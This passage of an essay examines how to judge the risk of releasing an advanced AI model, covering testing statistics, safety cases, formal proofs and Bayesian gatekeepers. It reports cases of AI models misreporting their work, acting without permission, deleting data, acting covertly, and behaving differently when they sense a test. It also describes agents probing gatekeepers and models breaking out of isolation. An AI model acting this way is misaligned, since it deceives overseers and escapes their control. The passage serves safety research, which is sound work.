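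The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it brings a total benefit of 100, including 5 in the first year. Otherwise it causes a permanent loss of 500. If society adopts it now, the expected result is

$$0.9\times100-0.1\times500=40.$$

This is positive, so adopting the technology now is better in expectation than never adopting it. But suppose a year of research would reveal whether the technology is safe. Society could then wait, lose the first year's benefit, and adopt the technology only if it is safe. The expected result is $0.9\times95=85.5$, more than twice that of adopting now.

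Waiting can be better even if the research is less reliable. If the research has a probability $r$ of uncovering a harmful technology and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth $35.5+50r$, which exceeds the 40 from adopting now whenever $r$ is above 9 percent. If society learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 35.5, and society should adopt the technology at once or look for a better way to learn about it. If society could reverse the harm after a year at a total loss of 5, adopting the technology now would be worth 89.5, so trial and error would be the better method.

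Much of the dispute over pausing AI is about $r$. *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that six months would not be enough. If Yudkowsky is right, a short pause would uncover little. If Christiano is right about how much researchers can learn from existing systems, even a fairly short delay could be valuable, as long as they use it to study those systems.

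In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors may be unable to stop using it. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up as time passes without a disaster and society grows more confident. When the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because society has more to lose by committing too early.

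This is a better description of what civilization usually does than either reckless exploration or permanent caution. But it assumes that society survives the disaster and can still change course in some sectors. If the first disaster would kill everyone, anyone alive to look back will have seen none, so their growing confidence may be mistaken.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too fast when they don't bear all the damage it may cause. A company that waits while others go ahead loses its share of the early benefit and still suffers if a competitor's technology proves ruinous. MIRI's list assumes an extreme version of this problem, in which five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Yudkowsky thinks even an agreement among all the leading developers would only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware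 and software stopped everywhere.

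## A single high-stakes deployment of an AI system

In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and was training and testing at a smaller scale to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. A developer with a finished model faces a similar decision about whether to release it, and can only partly reverse a release. The developer can shut off a model that runs on its own computers, but can't undo what the model has already done or recall copies that other people have downloaded.

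### What a guarantee for one decision has to state

Suppose the company's safety team reports that the model's rate of serious errors will approach zero as it gains experience. This doesn't help the board much, because it leaves open what will happen this year. It would be more useful for the team to report that, over the next year and at most a billion uses, releasing the model will raise the chance of a catastrophe by no more than 1 percentage point compared with keeping the current model in service. This bound would assume that the monitoring system stops at least 99 percent of the model's dangerous actions. If it stops only 90 percent, the increase could be 10 points.

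The report has to give the number of uses so that the board can judge the total risk, as in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's product of survival probabilities. It also has to compare the release with the alternatives, since keeping the current model has risks too. But a developer can make almost any release look safe by choosing a bad enough alternative. If it assumes that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, its own release adds little risk, even if the world faces a one in three chance of disaster either way. The report should give the absolute risk as well.

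Somebody should be able to check the assumptions before the decision. Testers can at least try to measure how many dangerous actions a monitor stops, but nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model has good intentions.

Even assumptions that people have checked may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how to allow for this. If $C$ is a catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument for safety is sound, then

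$$P(C)=P(C\mid A)\,P(A)+P(C\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 5 percent chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 20 percent. The total risk is then about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Refining the argument until it gives one in a billion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of a mistake would halve it.

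### How much clean tests can prove

Testing looks like the obvious way to get a number. If a model fails with probability $p$ each time, independently, its chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually report a 95 percent upper bound, which is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

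because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean tests, for example, the bound is 1 percent.

To keep the total risk over a billion uses to 1 percent, the failure rate per use must be about $10^{-11}$. The developer then needs about $3\times10^{11}$ tests without a failure, or 300 for every later use. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about $4.7\times10^{11}$.

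| Uses after release | Clean tests for a total risk of 1 percent | Time at 1,000 tests a second | Time for hour-long tests on 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 5 minutes | 30 hours |
| 1 million | 300 million | 3.5 days | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion | 300 billion | 9.5 years | 3,400 years |

A Bayesian calculation doesn't help much. Suppose the developer initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $n$ tests without a failure, the chance that the next $N$ uses will also be free of failures is $(n+1)/(n+N+1)$. A billion clean tests therefore give only an even chance of no failures in the next billion uses, and a 99 percent chance requires about 99 billion clean tests. A more favourable prior would reduce that number, but the developer would have to justify the prior.

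The numbers are even less helpful if the whole release counts as a single trial. One earlier release without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the chance that the next one ends in catastrophe, and three such releases lower the bound to 63 percent.

Engineers have known about this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers aircraft software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

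An AI developer can run many more copies than that. A million would cut the wait to about 14 months, so cheap computing has weakened this part of their argument. Running more copies helps only if the tests need no people or real equipment, and if the harm from a failure shows up quickly.

Repairs create another difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system that engineers debugged as they tested it. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times the expected time, because the common faults had gone and the rare ones took longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. The problem is worse for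 a neural network, since retraining it to fix one failure can change its behaviour elsewhere, and the earlier clean tests were of a different model.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even one critical failure per billion hours would mean about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so they didn't conclude that such strict requirements are pointless. But they found no way to show that complex software met such a requirement, even by combining test results with other evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a later edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also accepts that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

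Later work also used evidence that a program has no dangerous fault at all, an approach Strigini and Povyakalo analysed in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). Suppose reviewers are 90 percent sure that a model can't cause a catastrophe in its intended use. Unlike a bound from testing, this 90 percent doesn't shrink as the number of uses grows. But testing may do little to improve it. If a flawed model would fail once in 100 million uses, it has a 99 percent chance of passing a million tests, yet it will almost certainly fail within a billion uses. After a million clean tests, the risk of a catastrophe within a billion uses is still 9.9 percent.

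Testing can show that a model should *not* be released much more easily than it can show that it should. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over problems that did not take billions of tests to find. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's explanation that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

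### When the test differs from the real thing

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions of actual use. A million tests may consist of 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 small variations each. If the model handles all the variations of a scenario in the same way, the developer has effectively run 1,000 tests, and the upper bound is 0.3 percent instead of 0.0003 percent.

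The scenarios may also be the wrong ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) found that this problem can be worse for safety than for skill. They trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One agent flew a simulated quadcopter to a given place, and another, a small language model, handled customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

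Their explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than competent behaviour does. The shortest route to a new destination is easy to work out, but the safe route also depends on the dangers along the way. In a simple mathematical model of control, they proved that a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the controller when the controller must also withstand the worst possible disturbances. They measured how closely the agents copied their teachers, not how many accidents the agents had. Still, a developer who tests mostly on familiar tasks should expect to overestimate safety more than competence.

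A test also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 records of agents doing long tasks in software engineering, computer use and science. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free up disk space. The researchers asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and even the best found it in fewer than a third. A much smaller model they trained for this did better. If graders notice only one serious failure in ten, the upper bound after $n$ apparently clean tests is $30/n$. If they always miss a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

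Rahman and colleagues also found that a step is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. So a developer can't count each step of a long run as an independent trial.

Unlike aircraft software, a capable AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

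Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and colleagues looked for such an effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But models acted covertly less often when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

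Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of real uses but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, which it does 999 times in 1,000. It will fail about ten times in a million tests, so the developer would estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000, a thousandth of the true rate. More tests would make this estimate more precise but not more accurate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 accordingly recommend that developers track whether models recognize tests and set blocking thresholds.

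### Errors that developers can still correct

None of this matters much if the developer can safely learn from failures after release. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions never matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to notice errors and retrain the model. Online learning is good enough in such situations. A model that drafts a million routine letters might make 500 bad drafts before retraining fixes the problem, but that is only 0.05 percent of the total. In a high-stakes situation, any one of those 500 errors could be catastrophic.

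The UK's AI Security Institute uses the same distinction in its research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* also discusses newer methods of supervising AI that provably ensure a property such as honesty in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a billion uses could still include a thousand exceptions, and the proof doesn't limit how bad they are.

One of the institute's suggestions is to apply online training to the actions a model proposes, before it carries them out. The overseer can then reject a dangerous proposal before it does harm, and the model can learn from the rejection. This turns a high-stakes problem into a low-stakes one as long as the overseer recognizes the danger, so the overseer needs the same kind of knowledge as Kosoy's advisor. The institute also asks whether a model could decline doubtful cases, but acknowledges that its overseers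 would then learn less about those cases.

Whether training is low-stakes depends on how well the model is isolated. Training used to seem low-stakes because developers could discard a bad model and start again, but in 2026 agents under test reached real outside systems, so developers could no longer assume that a reset was enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends that developers train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, to find weaknesses before a model in training does. Developers have to check the isolation again for each more capable model.

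### Safety cases

Where errors can't be corrected, developers increasingly rely on safety cases, a method from aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It divides a main claim into narrower claims and gives evidence for each.

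OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or power plants, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

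The argument has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. A colleague outside the training team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a report, to which the team has to respond. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by 卜, lists the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

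This meets one requirement for a one-shot guarantee unusually well, since the developer says beforehand which discoveries would invalidate the conclusion. It doesn't automatically provide a number, though, and if the argument depends on several claims, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole.

Developers can do better if they arrange the safeguards so that any one of them is enough. Four independent safeguards that each fail 5 percent of the time would all fail at once about six times in a million. But in 1993 Butler and Finelli objected to this kind of calculation for systems that combine several separately written programs to achieve extreme reliability. They argued that no feasible experiment could show that such programs fail independently. AI safeguards may share a weakness too. If there is a 1 percent chance that a model can get past all four, the chance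 of joint failure when it tries is at least about 1 percent, however small the product of the separate failure rates.

thezvi considers OpenAI's guidelines a large improvement on current practice but doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count an attempt at a forbidden action as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because a model that has tried ten times and failed ten times has a spotless record only if the developer counts completed harm.

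The Indian Express points out that the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

Outside readers also need a way to check the evidence. That month, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less access than the company's chief executive had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential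 evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. The proposal would at least divide one large decision into several smaller ones, each with a chance to stop.

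### Proofs about a model of the world

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general three-part plan for using such proofs. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

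The boiler from the discussion of total risk gives a simple example. Suppose the pressure rises by at most 0.02 per step when the valve is shut and falls by at least 0.05 when it is open. The controller opens the valve whenever the pressure is 0.8 or more. If the pressure starts below 0.8, it can never exceed 0.82, because it rises only when it is below 0.8, and then by at most 0.02. The proof is short, requires no testing, and holds for any number of steps.

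The guarantee doesn't hold if the valve sticks. The designers can add this failure to the world model, perhaps with an upper limit on how often it occurs, and then prove a bound on the total risk. They can also allow for uncertainty by using ranges instead of exact values. If the pressure might rise by up to 0.1 per step, the same controller keeps it at or below 0.9. Wider ranges make the proof more trustworthy but leave the system less freedom to act.

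The verifier has probably advanced the most of the three parts. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check, and AI systems have become much better at this since. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme under Dalrymple that aims to put the wider plan into practice.

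The world model is a harder problem. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that its relevance to the physical world depends on a model and measurements that nobody can prove correct. Engineers can accept this limitation for a boiler or a power grid because they know the equations well enough. To prove that a chatbot will never help cause a disaster, they would need a world model that predicts what millions of people will do after reading the chatbot's answers, and a specification that defines which results count as disasters.

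Designers can prove that a separate gatekeeper blocks every action that could violate the specification, without proving anything about the AI itself. The results of Slutzky and colleagues are a good reason to do this. In their control problem, the safe teacher has a guarantee against every disturbance of limited size, but an agent that copies it perfectly on the training tasks doesn't have that guarantee on new ones. A gatekeeper checks each new action, however the agent chose it. For a broad release, though, the gatekeeper would still need the world model, which nobody has.

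### Bounds on harm from an uncertain observer

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gatekeeper that uses a set of hypotheses about the world rather than a single model. The gatekeeper weights the hypotheses by the evidence and estimates how likely an action is to cause harm under each. It blocks the action if the risk is too high under any hypothesis that remains plausible. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a similar idea to choose its own actions, whereas this gatekeeper evaluates the actions of another system.

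The true hypothesis may have little weight. Bengio and colleagues use a general fact about Bayesian updating to limit this danger. If the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with weight $w$, the probability that its weight *ever* falls below $\delta w$ is at most $\delta$. With a starting weight of one in 1,000 and $\delta=0.01$, there is at least a 99 percent chance that its weight stays at or above one in 100,000 for the whole run. The observations don't have to be independent, so this bound avoids one of the main weaknesses of the 3/n rule.

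The average risk over all the hypotheses is at least the true hypothesis's weight times the true risk. The true risk is therefore at most the average divided by that weight, or 100,000 times the average in this example. To keep the total true risk over a billion actions to 1 percent, the gatekeeper has to block every action with an average risk above $10^{-16}$. Adding the 1 percent chance that the true hypothesis lost too much weight brings the overall bound to 2 percent.

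This guarantee has the right form, since it covers a finite horizon and bounds the total risk. But it is hard to see how a trained network could estimate probabilities as small as $10^{-16}$, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the necessary estimates for realistic systems. The bound also assumes that somebody has defined harm and that the list includes the truth.

The agent may also search for plans that an approximate gatekeeper misjudges. If the gatekeeper wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 dangerous plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build the gatekeeper as a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It would then have one less reason to cooperate with the agent, but it would still make errors that the agent could exploit.

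A developer could apply the same reasoning to the release itself. Suppose it gives a weight of 90 percent to the hypothesis that the model is as safe as it looks, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 percent. It gives 9 percent to the hypothesis that the safeguards are weaker than the developer thinks, which raises the chance to 1 percent, and 1 percent to the hypothesis that the model is hiding dangerous intentions, which raises it to 50 percent. The weighted average risk is 0.6 percent, which is below a limit of 1 percent. If the developer instead uses the worst plausible hypothesis, the risk is 1 percent if it ignores hypotheses with a weight below 5 percent, and 50 percent if it includes all three.

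The developer needs evidence that would look different if the model were hiding its intentions. Additional ordinary tests won't provide it, because a model that hides its intentions would pass them too. It could come, for example, from studying the model's internal workings or from monitoring the model when it has no sign that anyone is watching.
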